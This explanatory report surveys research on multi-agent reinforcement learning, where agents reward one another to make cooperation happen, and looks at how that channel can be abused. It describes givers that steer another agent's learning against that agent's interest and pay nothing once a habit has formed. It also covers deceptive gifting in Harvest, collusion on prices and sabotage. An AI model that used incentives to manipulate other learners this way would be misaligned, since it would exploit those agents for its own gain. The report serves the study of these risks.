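# Safety threats to agents that cooperate through incentives: scenarios and learned behaviours

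## What is an incentivised multi-agent setup, and what can go wrong in it?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. The action also changes the state, which affects the rewards available later. The agent picks actions using a policy, usually a neural network that turns an observation into a probability for each action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, a sum of rewards over time in which later ones count for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In the simplest methods, the agent plays an episode, and the algorithm then makes the actions that came before a high return more probable. The update uses only the size of the reward, regardless of where it came from or why.

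When several agents learn in one environment, the next state and each agent's reward depend on what all of them do. Each agent's best policy therefore depends on the others' policies, which keep changing as they learn. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, explain that one player experiences the other player's learning as a change in the environment. Mathematical guarantees for a single learner no longer hold in this setting, and a policy that earned high reward a thousand episodes ago may earn little now because another agent has adapted to it.

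In an incentivised multi-agent setup, agents can send one another rewards or penalties in addition to the rewards they get from the environment. This is meant to encourage self-interested agents to cooperate, but it is risky because it also lets one agent influence which behaviours another agent's training reinforces.

### Social dilemmas

Incentives are needed only where self-interest leads agents away from cooperation. This happens in a social dilemma, where each agent gains by defecting, yet all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. With two players and two choices, there are four payoffs: R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection, T the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and S the "sucker" payoff for cooperating with a defector.

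The best-known case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version that DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation* gives, two suspects sit in separate cells. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If one testifies against the other, the one who testifies goes free and the silent one serves three. If both testify, both serve two. Counting each year as −1 gives this table, with the row player's payoff first:

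| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Defecting saves a player one year whatever the other does (0 against −1, or −2 against −3). Both players can see this, so both defect and get −2, although each would get −1 if both cooperated. If a player can count on receiving an incentive of more than 1 for cooperating, and nothing for defecting, that player does better by cooperating whatever the other does.

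Leibo and colleagues count a game as a social dilemma when its payoffs meet four conditions:

- R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- R > S: mutual cooperation beats being exploited.
- 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
- T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), or both.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent may defect out of greed (the temptation to exploit a partner that cooperates) or fear (the expectation that its partner will defect). Other games have only one of these motives, so an incentive must address the one that is present. A reward that outweighs greed does not stop an agent from defecting out of fear.

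Real cooperation, such as fishing sustainably or keeping a river clean, is rarely a single move. It is a course of behaviour that an agent has to learn before it can choose it. Leibo and colleagues therefore define a sequential social dilemma as a game of many steps together with two separate sets of policies, one cooperative and one defecting. They play policies from the two sets against each other and enter the long-run returns in the table as R, P, S and T. The game and its policy sets form a sequential social dilemma if the four conditions hold from at least one state of the game. Researchers have to judge which policies belong in each set. In the apple-collecting game Gathering, a player can fire a beam that knocks the other out for a while, and the researchers treated policies that fire often as defecting, policies that seldom fire as cooperative, and policies in between as belonging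 to neither set.

A payoff table cannot predict what a group of learners will do. Gathering and a hunting game called Wolfpack both reduced to a Prisoner's Dilemma, but when the researchers gave the agents the capacity for more complex strategies, the agents became more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. This is why most of the evidence on incentives comes from running games.

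### Three test games

Escape Room is the smallest of the games. Yang, Li and colleagues designed it for LIO, an algorithm with which each agent learns what rewards to give the others (*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, 2020). N agents begin at a start position and can move to a lever or to a door. The door opens only if M of them, fewer than N, go to the lever. An agent that leaves through the open door gets +10 and ends the episode. An agent loses 1 for pulling the lever, and also for any move it makes while too few agents are at the lever. With two agents and one needed at the lever, the best possible total is 9, because the agent that leaves gets 10 and the one at the lever gets −1. Neither agent therefore has a reason to go to the lever unless the other rewards it for doing so.

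*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) introduced Cleanup, a game in which agents collect apples worth 1 each from a field. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up in a river away from the field, and each episode starts with the river too dirty for any to grow. Somebody has to clean it, but cleaning earns no reward and keeps an agent away from the apples. The original version had five agents, which could also fine each other with a beam that took 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's. Yang and colleagues removed the beam and shrank the map. They also fixed the direction in which agents face so that none could clean while standing among the apples. Results from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable.

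In Harvest, agents cooperate by limiting how many apples they pick. Apples grow back faster when other apples are close by. In the version that Hughes and colleagues used, an empty spot has a 5% chance per step of growing an apple if three or more lie within two squares, 0.5% if there is one, and zero if there are none. If agents strip a patch bare, it never recovers within the episode. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) uses a variant with separate patches, where the only dilemma is whether to leave the last apple in each patch.

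Harvest also shows how learning itself can cause agents to overharvest. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduced the game and tested independent learners in it. At first the agents wandered at random and apples stayed plentiful. From about episode 900 they were good enough at collecting apples to strip the map, and at the low point they gathered less than half as many as when they had acted at random. The group's total began to recover around episode 1,500, once the agents had learned to use a beam that removes its target from play for 25 steps. Fewer agents were then harvesting at any one time, and the apples survived. The total returned to its old level through constant conflict, so a high total does not by itself show that the agents have learned to cooperate.

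### Three ways to get cooperation

Designers who want agents to cooperate in such games can change what the agents care about, put someone in charge of rewards, or let the agents reward one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) draws much the same distinction, between cooperative dispositions, "top down" incentives from a system designer, and "bottom up" incentives between the agents.

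Inequity aversion is a built-in preference. Hughes and colleagues gave agents one penalty for earning less than the others and another for earning more, which they compare to envy and guilt. In Harvest, one envious agent in a group of five was enough to keep the apples growing because it fined agents that over-harvested, but the fines destroyed a lot of reward. In Cleanup, guilt worked better than envy and wasted less reward. But it required a large share of guilty agents, and the researchers call these agents "quite exploitable" because an agent without guilt can leave the cleaning to them.

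A central planner outside the game rewards and punishes agents to raise their combined payoff. The planner that Baumann and colleagues proposed in 2020 predicts how each agent's learning will respond to a reward and sets rewards accordingly. The outcome then depends on the planner's aims and the accuracy of its predictions.

Peer incentivisation needs neither a shared preference nor a planner. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a setting in which all agents can reward or penalise each other. In the model of *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026), an agent gives up an amount ε to change another's payoff by δ. A reward raises their total payoff whenever δ is larger than ε, but a punishment always lowers it because both agents lose. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in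 Mixed-Motive Games* (2026) argues in favour of punishment that it needs no extra supply of rewards to hand out. Both points are right about the immediate effects, but whether punishment is worthwhile depends on how much defection it prevents later.

What sets peer incentives apart is the source of the reward. In ordinary multi-agent learning the environment fixes the reward, and one agent can affect another only by acting in the shared world. Under Yang and colleagues' scheme, agent j learns from

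total reward of j = environment reward of j + the sum of incentives from all other agents.

The recipient's algorithm maximises the whole sum, while the giver's incentive function learns to increase the giver's own environment reward minus a penalty for the incentives it gives. The recipient therefore trains on a signal that the giver has tuned for its own benefit, and in this scheme it cannot refuse that signal. Other agents can exploit a guilty agent too, but its guilt stays as the designer set it. With incentives, every other agent contributes to the recipient's reward, and each has its own aims and is still learning.

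### Chelărescu's warning

*Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) reviews research on methods that let agents reshape each other's reward functions, which Chelărescu calls "social learning". He argues that these methods help groups escape social dilemmas but also give agents unprecedented access to each other's learning, so one agent can lead another into policies that are not in the other's interest. Most of the work he surveyed used populations of identical or very similar agents, where an agent risks little by trusting the judgement behind another's reward. He asks what happens when one member competes with the rest and can still reward them.

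His main example uses Harvest. An agent with an unlimited supply of gifts rewards the others for exploring less of the map. They learn to stay put, so the giver has most of the apples to itself and can even exhaust them.

He starts from Bond and Robinson's definition of deception, "false communication that tends to benefit the communicator", and adapts it so that an agent deceives by hiding its true intentions or by deliberately convincing others that a sub-optimal strategy is in their best interest. This fits his own Harvest example awkwardly. The gifts are real, and the recipients get exactly what the channel delivers. Anything false is in what the payments lead them to learn about the rest of the map. The words "hiding" and "deliberately" also require something like intent, but an incentive function trained by gradient ascent could arrive at the same payments without representing anyone's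 beliefs, and the recipient would lose just as much. A definition built on deception is therefore too narrow to cover the harms that worry him.

The review goes on to vary nine assumptions:

- training is centralised;
- agents can form teams;
- agents can choose their partners;
- information is imperfect;
- a central coordinator is benevolent;
- everyone's behaviour keeps shifting;
- one side knows things the other does not;
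- practice against copies of oneself fails to prepare an agent for deceivers;
- cooperating agents have different goals.

Lin and colleagues manipulated what one member of a team with centralised training observed in the video game StarCraft II, and the team's win rate fell from 98.9% to 0%. This result shows how much one compromised member can harm a team, but it provides little evidence about incentives.

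The review contains no experiments, and most of what it presents as evidence is cautions from other papers. Yang and colleagues, for instance, call it an open question how to stop an agent from misusing its incentive function to exploit others. The claim that guilty agents can be exploited has more support, since Hughes and colleagues found that guilt fails when too few agents have it, but guilt is a built-in preference and involves no payment. The review gives a good reason to run experiments but almost no basis for saying how often the harm occurs. Yang and colleagues' paper already contained one relevant observation. When they paired an agent that could pay with an ordinary learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the ordinary learner came to cooperate and the paying agent defected. Whether that counts as exploitation depends on how much the paying agent paid.

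### Sorting the threats

Deception covers too few of the threats, so it is more useful to sort them by who ends up worse off. Intent still matters in a limited sense that applies to learning programs. Either somebody built or trained an agent to cause the harm, or the harm results from agents each pursuing their own reward in the ordinary way.

| Who is harmed | Someone sets out to cause it | Ordinary learning produces it |
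|---|---|---|
| Recipient | An attacker pays it into a ruinous policy | A giver learns to pay less than cooperation costs |
| Giver | A partner holds back cooperation to raise the price | Payments go to conduct that helps nobody |
| The group | A saboteur gets honest members punished | Fines consume the gains, or incentives feed on one another |
| Outsiders | Firms deploy agents to fix prices | Pricing agents find out for themselves that high prices pay |

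The failures in the right-hand column are easy to underrate because they involve no bad actors. Screening out bad actors would not have prevented either of the following examples. Late in training, one of Yang and colleagues' agents in Cleanup rewarded a scripted test partner that fired the cleaning beam but missed the waste. The agent's regular partner no longer missed, and the researchers suspect that the agent had "forgotten" the difference between hitting and missing. Altmann and colleagues found that LIO agents cooperated well in the Prisoner's Dilemma at its original payoffs but much less once the payoffs were rescaled. The dilemma was the same, but the agents had learned to give rewards of a particular size.

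Hammond and colleagues divide multi-agent failures into miscoordination (agents with the same goal fail to work together), conflict (agents with different goals fail to work together) and collusion (agents cooperate where they should not). The top three rows of the table belong mostly under conflict and the bottom row under collusion. Exploitation fits least well, because they define conflict as an outcome that could be improved for some agent without making another worse off, and exploiting one agent for another's benefit may leave no such improvement.

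## How does an agent learn to reward another into cooperating?

The obvious way to let agents reward one another is to add a "give reward" action to the ones they already have, such as moving or picking apples. Each agent then has to learn, using its ordinary learning algorithm, when giving reward is worthwhile. This is hard because the reward is given in one episode and its effect comes in another.

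Suppose that in two-player Escape Room agent A sends agent B a reward of 2 whenever B goes to the lever. B's behaviour changes only when its algorithm next updates its policy, and then only slightly, so many episodes may pass before B goes to the lever reliably. A's algorithm credits each action with the rewards that follow it in the same episode. A benefits when B pulls the lever, but in that episode B would have pulled it without the reward. If giving the reward reduces A's own reward, that loss is the only effect of giving within the episode, so training makes A give less often.

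A could wait to see what effect its rewards have. Yang and colleagues tried this in a one-sided Escape Room where only one of the two agents can use the door. The giver kept its behaviour fixed while the recipient learned over many episodes. The giver then updated once, using the average reward it received in a final set of test episodes. Cooperation improved, but slowly, because each update took a batch of episodes. In LIO, their main algorithm, the giver instead calculates how its rewards changed the recipient's policy.

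### One round of LIO

Each LIO agent has an incentive function, a neural network trained separately from its policy. The network takes the agent's own observation and the other agents' actions, and outputs a reward for each of the other agents. The minimum reward is 0, so agents cannot fine each other. The researchers capped rewards at 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2 in Escape Room and Cleanup, so that an agent could always offer more than another would lose by cooperating.

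Agent j's policy has parameters θⱼ, and agent i's incentive function has parameters ηᵢ. A round of training has four steps.

1. All agents play an episode, and each recipient collects its total reward: environment reward plus everyone's payments.
2. The recipient updates its policy: θ̂ⱼ = θⱼ + β Σₜ ∇log πⱼ(aₜ | oₜ) Gₜ. Here πⱼ(aₜ | oₜ) is the probability that j's policy gave to the action it took at step t, Gₜ is the discounted total reward from that step onward, and β is the learning rate. This is ordinary policy learning, with payments counted as reward.
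3. All agents play a second episode with their updated policies.
4. The giver adjusts ηᵢ to raise Jᵢ = (expected discounted environment reward of i in the second episode) − α Σₜ γᵗ (payments by i in the first episode). The coefficient α sets how heavily payments count against the giver.

In step 4 the giver needs to know how a small change in its incentive function would have changed its own return. The chain rule splits this into two factors for each recipient:

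∇Jᵢᵉⁿᵛ = Σⱼ (change in θ̂ⱼ per change in ηᵢ) × (change in i's environment return per change in θ̂ⱼ).

The first factor measures how much the incentive changed the recipient's policy. The giver can compute it because Gₜ in step 2 includes the incentives. The second factor, which comes from the second episode, measures how much that change helped the giver. If an incentive moved the recipient toward the lever, and having the recipient there got the giver through the door, the product is positive and the incentive grows. Recipients also have to explore, because step 2 covers only actions that the recipient took, so an incentive for an action it never tries has no effect on its policy.

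LIO is an opponent-shaping method, in which an agent chooses its behaviour to influence how another agent learns. An earlier method, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), influences others through its ordinary moves in the game and predicts their next update. A LIO agent instead gives others rewards and waits for them to update before updating itself. When Yang and colleagues tried a variant that used one episode for both updates, its results varied more and it gave more reward than it needed to.

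In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose A gives B a reward of c for cooperating and d for defecting. If A cooperates, B gets c − 1 by cooperating and d by defecting. If A defects, B gets c − 3 by cooperating and d − 2 by defecting. In both cases, cooperation is better for B by c − d − 1, and B's update changes its probability of cooperating in proportion to that difference. B's cooperation raises A's payoff by 2 whatever A does (from −3 to −1, or from −2 to 0). A's update therefore raises c and lowers d, and once c exceeds d by more than 1, B's probability of cooperating rises. Yang and colleagues prove that when both agents give rewards, they converge to mutual cooperation.

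Their proof leaves out the cost term. Without it, A raises c by the same amount in every round, and the equations don't stop the increase once B has been paid enough. The experiment on this game also set α to 0, so only the cap of 3 limited what A could pay for an act that costs B 1. In the other games the researchers charged for payments, and they found α difficult to set. The charge pushes payments toward zero from the first update, before either agent has learned what payments do. If α is too large, the giver stops paying, but if α is zero, the giver may pay for things that serve no purpose.

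### What the giver must know, and what the recipient cannot do

In its basic form, LIO gives each giver the recipients' exact policy parameters and updates. *D3C* (2020), which presents a rival algorithm, objects that every agent then needs access to every other agent's policy, incentive function and return, which is hard to scale or decentralise. Yang and colleagues had already partly addressed this with a decentralised version of LIO, which models another agent's policy from its observed behaviour and calculates a fictitious update for that model. This version solved Escape Room with two and three players, though it learned more slowly.

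The decentralised giver still has to observe or estimate what the other agent sees, does and earns in rewards, and has to know that the other agent learns by reinforcement. Yang and colleagues argue that these conditions hold wherever incentives are feasible, because a rational giver needs the same information anyway. That seems too strong, since an agent can reward another for cleaning a river without knowing what the cleaner saw or what else it earned. LIO needs the extra information because it predicts how the reward will change the other agent's policy.

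The recipient has to accept every payment. Yang and colleagues suggest that a more intelligent agent might accept only some incentives, depending on how it appraises the others' behaviour, and Chelărescu lists refusal based on the giver's reputation as a direction for research. Refusal would be hard because each payment is a gain when it arrives, so a recipient that judged payments one at a time would have no reason to turn any down. To refuse any, it would have to judge what the payments were training it to do.

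Jᵢ doesn't measure how well the recipient does, so the recipient's welfare matters to the giver only where it affects the giver's own environment reward. This is why Yang and colleagues leave the misuse of incentive functions as an open problem. They suggest drawing on research on reward tampering, which studies agents that interfere with the process that produces their rewards. LIO also accounts for an incentive's effects only one update ahead, so it misses benefits or harms that take many updates to appear. Yang and colleagues list this as another open problem.

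### Dividing the gain in Escape Room

Suppose that in two-player Escape Room, agent A gives agent B an amount p of its own reward for going to the lever. B loses 1 by going to the lever and A receives 10 at the door, so B ends with p − 1 and A with 10 − p. Both would get 0 by staying at the start, so B gains if p is above 1 and A gains if p is below 10. Their combined gain is 9 for any p.

| Payment p | Agent at the lever | Agent at the door | Total |
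|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 9.5 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 8.9 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |

With an incentive of 0.5, B loses by going to the lever, and would not go there if it had learned its own interests correctly. From 1.1 upward both agents gain, but their shares differ greatly. Nothing in LIO favours an equal split. Once the incentive is enough to bring B to the lever, increasing it gains A nothing and adds to A's cost term. With incentives capped at 2, a single one can leave B with at most 1 of the total reward of 9.

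Either agent could take either role, but each would rather be the one that rewards the other and leaves through the door. Which agent gets that role depends on how their early learning happens to go. A total return near 9 shows that the agents solved the game, but it is equally consistent with every row of the table.

### The 2020 results

Yang and colleagues ran each method 20 times in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Escape Room and 5 times in Cleanup. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two LIO agents came close to the best joint reward of −2. In Escape Room, LIO agents came close to 9 with two players and to the maximum of 8 with three, two of whom must pull the lever. They also reached the optimum with five players, three of whom must be at the lever. Agents that settled at the lever had received incentives for going there and almost none for other moves, while the agents that left through the door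 received very little.

Ordinary policy-gradient learners that could not reward each other either stayed at the start or went to the closed door, and their total reward was negative. When given a "give reward" action, both policy-gradient learners and LOLA agents sometimes solved the game, but their results varied widely from run to run. The researchers take this as strong evidence that conventional reinforcement learning is ill-suited to learning incentives because of the delay.

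The comparison was not quite even, however. An agent with a "give reward" action lost the full amount of each gift from the reward that trained its policy. A LIO agent's gifts penalized its incentive function but not its policy, and in Escape Room the incentive function learned from that penalty at a tenth of the rate at which it learned from the benefits of giving. Yang and colleagues argue that only the part of the agent that gives should bear the penalty. That is reasonable, but it means that the baselines faced a larger penalty as well as a longer delay, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

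In Cleanup, one LIO agent stayed at the river and cleaned while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. On maps of 7 × 7 and 10 × 10 squares, the two together collected considerably more apples than ordinary learners or inequity-averse agents, and came close to the total of a centrally trained pair that maximised joint reward. The ordinary learners also learned to clean, but then competed with each other for the apples.

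This result is weaker evidence for incentives than it first appears. *D3C* tested ordinary learners in the same small version of Cleanup, using a different standard algorithm (A2C), and found that they came close to the maximum without rewarding each other. It concludes that this setting does not distinguish the methods. The test did not rerun LIO, so it does not contradict the division of labour, but it undermines the claim that the agents needed rewards from each other to do well there. Escape Room remains the better evidence, because the agent at the lever can only lose unless another agent rewards it.

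Later methods have mostly stopped trying to learn incentives. Altmann and colleagues compared LIO with MATE, in which agents exchange tokens of a fixed value, and with their own method, DRIVE, which sets incentives by a formula. Under DRIVE, an agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts this from its own recent average reward and sends back the difference, which is used to adjust both agents' rewards. If one agent defects against a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the defector's reward changes from 0 to −3 and the cooperator's from −3 to 0. Each agent then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

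Over 20 runs per method, DRIVE and MATE produced more cooperation than LIO in a 12-player Harvest and in a coin game where agents can pick up coins that belong to others. When the researchers let the size of the environment rewards drift during training, LIO held up in the four-player coin game but deteriorated elsewhere, while DRIVE held up in nearly all cases. However, DRIVE relies on neighbours to reply truthfully, and setting payments by formula in this way exposes every agent to false reports. LIO does not need truthful replies, but its learned payments expose the recipient to the giver's objective.

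### Who pays for the gift?

Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents the plain "give reward" action that LIO was meant to improve on, and varied where the gift came from. Ten agents played Harvest with the usual beam for removing rivals and a second beam that split a gift of 1 equally among all agents within range. The agents learned by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, and had no model of one another. They could not tell each other apart either, so no agent could favour those that had been generous to it. The experiment compared three rules with a game that had no gifting:

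- Zero-sum: the giver loses exactly what it gives and can give as often as it likes.
- Fixed budget: each agent starts an episode with 40 units that it can only give away.
- Replenished budget: an agent starts with nothing and gains 1 unit to give for every 2 apples it collects.

Only the zero-sum rule helped. Groups with a gifting budget and groups without gifting both stripped the map between about episodes 1,500 and 3,500, then recovered. The performance of zero-sum groups dipped briefly and peaked around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others. The curves average only four settings of the learning parameters, so they are limited evidence for a general conclusion.

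Most of the effect seems to have come from agents learning to avoid accidental gifts, not from agents rewarding each other for leaving apples on the trees. During training, the algorithm makes agents act at random some of the time, so they sometimes gave by accident. Under the zero-sum rule, the giver lost 1 unit of reward if anyone stood in range. Lupu and Precup think that agents therefore learned to remove whoever stood in front of them, and became accurate with the first beam before overharvesting made that skill useful. The firing records fit this explanation. During most of the period when other groups were depleting the map, zero-sum agents fired about a quarter as often as agents without gifting, yet they kept more of their rivals out of play.

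Gifts may also have worked partly as intended. When the researchers disabled both beams and retested the same agents, those from zero-sum groups harvested more sustainably between episodes 1,500 and 3,000. Lupu and Precup believe that the agents had used gifts to encourage restraint. But the restraint did not last. Under all three rules the agents almost stopped giving, since an agent does best by accepting gifts and spending its own time on apples. The delay would lead one to expect this decline in giving, and LIO's calculation through the recipient's update is designed to prevent it.

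The gifting rules matter for safety because they differ in how much reward an agent gives up to influence another. A zero-sum giver loses reward with every gift, so it benefits from steering another agent only if the change in behaviour brings back more than it gave. Chelărescu's example of an agent that rewards the others for staying out of most of the map depends on an unlimited supply of gifts. If the gifts came out of its own reward, the agent would need to recover them in apples. An agent with a fixed budget cannot use it for anything else, so even a tiny advantage justifies giving it away. Under the replenished budget, influence grows with success, and an agent that had already taken most of the apples would also have the most to give to keep others away.

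Budgets also add reward to the system. Ten agents with 40 units each can add 400 units to an episode, and Lupu and Precup warn that enough of this gifting could draw a group away from the task. Under the zero-sum rule, gifts leave the group's total reward unchanged.

LIO is closer to the budget rules than its cost term suggests. The recipient gets the full payment, but the giver's policy isn't trained on the loss. In Cleanup, the researchers set α to 0.0001, so a payment of 2 counted as a penalty of 0.0002 in training the incentive function, while each apple was worth 1. With a penalty that small, a giver has little reason to limit its payments. This suits an experiment on whether incentives can work at all, but reveals little about how agents would behave if they had to fund their payments.

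Later work builds on the zero-sum rule. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) extends it to any game with a payoff table. The paper uses it mainly in coordination games, which have several stable outcomes, and gifts are meant to make the outcome that is best for everybody more likely. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024), each agent keeps one fraction of its own reward at every step and gives the other fractions away. The fractions add up to 1, so an agent can give only what it has just received.

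Even a zero-sum rule does not guarantee that the giver gives up reward. If an agent's reward at some step is negative, dividing it up passes part of the loss to the others. *D3C* redistributes losses between agents in the same way and describes the result as stealing, because the agent that passes on a loss gets immediate relief and the one that receives it cannot opt out. A zero-sum rule guarantees that an agent gives up reward to influence others only if agents can pass on gains but not losses, or if the recipient can refuse.

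## Can a cooperating agent end up worse off than if it had refused?

An agent that cooperates in return for incentives gives something up each time, and it benefits only if the incentives outweigh the loss. LIO does not require the giver to offer that much. Here, an agent is exploited if it ends up with less, including incentives, than if it had refused to cooperate. An agent that gets a small share of a large gain has made a poor bargain, but it is not exploited, because it is still better off than if it had refused.

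A giver can exploit a recipient without a hostile aim, just by keeping its incentives small while the recipient continues to cooperate out of habit.

### A payment just above the cost of cooperating

Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma only agent A can pay, and it gives agent B 1.1 for cooperating and nothing for defecting. Without the payment, cooperating would lower B's payoff by 1 whatever A does, so the payment makes cooperating the better choice for B. Nobody pays A, so A still does better by defecting. B ends with −3 + 1.1 = −1.9 and A with 0 − 1.1 = −1.1. Each would have received −2 if both had defected, so B gains 0.1 and A gains 0.9.

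| What happens | B (recipient) | A (giver) |
|---|---|---|
| Both defect, no payment | −2 | −2 |
| B cooperates for 1.1 | −1.9 | −1.1 |
| B cooperates for 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| B cooperates for 3 | 0 | −3 |
| B cooperates for nothing | −3 | 0 |

Both agents gain at any payment between 1 and 2. Above 2, A pays more than B's cooperation is worth to it.

When Yang and colleagues paired a defecting LIO agent with an ordinary learner that cooperated, the joint reward was about −3. That doesn't show whether the recipient gained or lost, because the joint reward is −3 in every row of the table where B cooperates. Payments cost the giver nothing in that experiment, so it had no reason to keep them near 1, and the recipient may well have ended above −2.

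There is a theoretical reason to expect that an agent paid to cooperate will not end up worse off than if it had refused, provided the payments stay fixed. Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024), in *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, study users who each choose a payment rule and then let their agents play a long repeated game under it. The agents are no-regret learners, so in the long run each agent's average reward is at least what the best single action would have earned against the same play by the others. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection gives each player 1/3. A user who offers slightly more than 1/3 for cooperation ends with almost 5/3, and the recipient ends with just over the 1/3 it would have had without the payment.

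Kolumbus and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium between two such users, neither does worse than it would without payments. A user that did worse could return whatever it received and cancel its own payments, which would restore the original game. The argument does not extend to three or more players, because one player may be unable to undo payments between the others. It also requires the rules to stay fixed until the agents finish adapting to them.

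B is at risk if the payment changes after B has adapted to it. If A stops paying, B gets −3 per round until it learns to defect again. Each round at a payment of 1.1 earned B 0.1 more than mutual defection, and each unpaid round earns it 1 less, so one unpaid round cancels the gain from ten paid ones. If A pays for 1,000 rounds and B then takes more than 100 rounds to relearn, B would have done better to refuse from the start.

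### Why payments fall once the habit has formed

A LIO giver sets its payments by weighing their effect on the recipient's next update against their cost. Suppose the recipient's policy network, like LIO's, scores each of two actions and turns the scores into probabilities. If the recipient cooperates with probability q, an extra unit of payment shifts those scores, on average, in proportion to q(1 − q), which is 0.25 when q is 0.5 and about 0.01 when q is 0.99. Once the recipient cooperates reliably, extra payment has almost no effect on its behaviour but still costs the giver as much per unit, so training lowers the payment.

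The recipient is slow to respond for the same reason. If the payment drops below the cost of cooperating, the update away from cooperation is also proportional to q(1 − q). Random exploration helps the recipient find out that it would now do better by defecting, but designers usually reduce exploration as training goes on.

Yang and colleagues observed a cooperating agent doing worse than if it had refused in the one-sided Escape Room, where only the giver can use the door and the recipient loses 1 whenever it moves. When two ordinary learners played, the recipient learned to stay where it was and got 0. When a LIO agent took the giver's role, the pair's total came close to the maximum of 9, but the recipient's average reward lay between −1 and 0. The researchers' explanation is that the recipient had come to favour the lever early in training and, as its exploration declined, might not return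 to staying put even when the payments no longer covered its loss of 1.

The recipient would have received 0 by refusing, so this is exploitation. Yang and colleagues mention it in an appendix to explain one curve in a result they count as a success. It is based on 20 runs, which makes it some of the better evidence that the problem occurs.

A giver that planned the whole interaction in advance would do much the same on purpose. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) studies an employer who pays a worker for each success over T rounds. The worker uses a common kind of no-regret algorithm, called mean-based, which tracks what each action would have earned in total so far and rarely picks one whose total is well below the best. If each round can only succeed or fail, the employer's best plan is to offer one fixed contract for the first part of the interaction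 and pay nothing for the rest.

In their example a success is worth 1 to the employer, and the worker has three options:

| Effort | Cost to worker | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Full | 1/2 | 1 |

The employer can earn at most 1/3 per round with a contract that never changes. Suppose it instead pays slightly more than 2/3 per success for the first half of the T rounds. The worker chooses full effort and earns about 1/6 per round. Moderate effort would have earned about as much, so both options have a running total of about T/12 at the halfway point.

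Then the payments stop. Full effort now loses 1/2 per round, and its total soon falls behind. Moderate effort loses only 1/6 per round, so until the last round its total stays above zero, the total for no effort. The worker therefore makes a moderate effort without pay throughout the second half. It ends with about 0, and the employer averages 5/12 per round.

Even so, the worker loses only its earlier earnings. It does not end up worse off than if it had never worked, because a no-regret learner must eventually do at least as well as it would have by always taking any single action, including doing nothing. An ordinary policy-gradient learner has no such guarantee, and the recipient in the one-sided Escape Room fell below zero.

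The employer also has to know when the game will end. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that the employer's advantage over a fixed contract shrinks sharply if it is unsure of T. In the example, the worker would stop soon after round T, when the total for moderate effort fell below zero.

Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, explains that such a learner can be manipulated because it relies on stale averages, in which payments that ended long ago still count in an action's favour. A stricter standard, no swap regret, compares the learner's reward with what it would have earned by replacing every use of one action with some other action. A learner that meets this standard must judge each action by the rounds in which it took it. When it switches to unpaid work, it starts a new record, which soon shows that the work does not pay. Hartline gives a proof that in simple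 repeated games, nobody can gain more from a no-swap-regret learner in the long run than by committing to one strategy from the start.

The proof does not cover games such as Cleanup, because games with several moves in sequence need stronger conditions. The stricter standard may also leave the worker worse off. Against a learner with no swap regret, an employer can do no better than the best fixed contract. But Guruganesh and colleagues found a range of contracts in which both sides do better than that when the worker is mean-based and the employer changes its terms.

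### Measuring exploitation

Chelărescu ran the first experiments aimed directly at this problem in his master's thesis, written in the same year as his review. Chelărescu (2021), in *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measures the exploitation of agent i in episode t as

eᵢ(t) = max(0, Gᵢ(t) without incentives − Gᵢ(t) with incentives).

G is the agent's return. The first term comes from independent learners that cannot give each other incentives, and the second from a group of LIO agents, with incentives included in the return. A positive value means the agent would have done better among independent learners. He calls an incentive fair if it at least equals what the recipient gives up by not following a policy that always rejects incentives. An incentive that barely covers this loss therefore counts as fair, however much the giver keeps.

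A test of LIO used two-player Escape Room with the reward at the door cut from 10 to 1.1. Both agents then gain only if the payment is between 1 and 1.1, compared with between 1 and 10 in the original game.

Independent learners in the modified game stayed at the start and got 0 each. With LIO, one agent took the whole reward at the door while the other kept going to the lever after the incentives had stopped. An agent that goes to the lever without an incentive loses 1, so by this measure its exploitation is 1. The pair's total was still slightly positive, at 1.1 − 1 = 0.1, so the total alone would have looked like successful cooperation.

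The thesis has not been peer reviewed and gives no number of runs or random seeds, so its curves could come from a single run. Chelărescu also kept LIO's default settings, which its designers had tuned for a door reward of 10. Altmann and colleagues found that LIO has trouble with rescaled rewards, so some of the failure may come from poor tuning in a game that left little room for error. The unpaid worker result is more credible because Yang and colleagues had already reported a similar case with the original reward.

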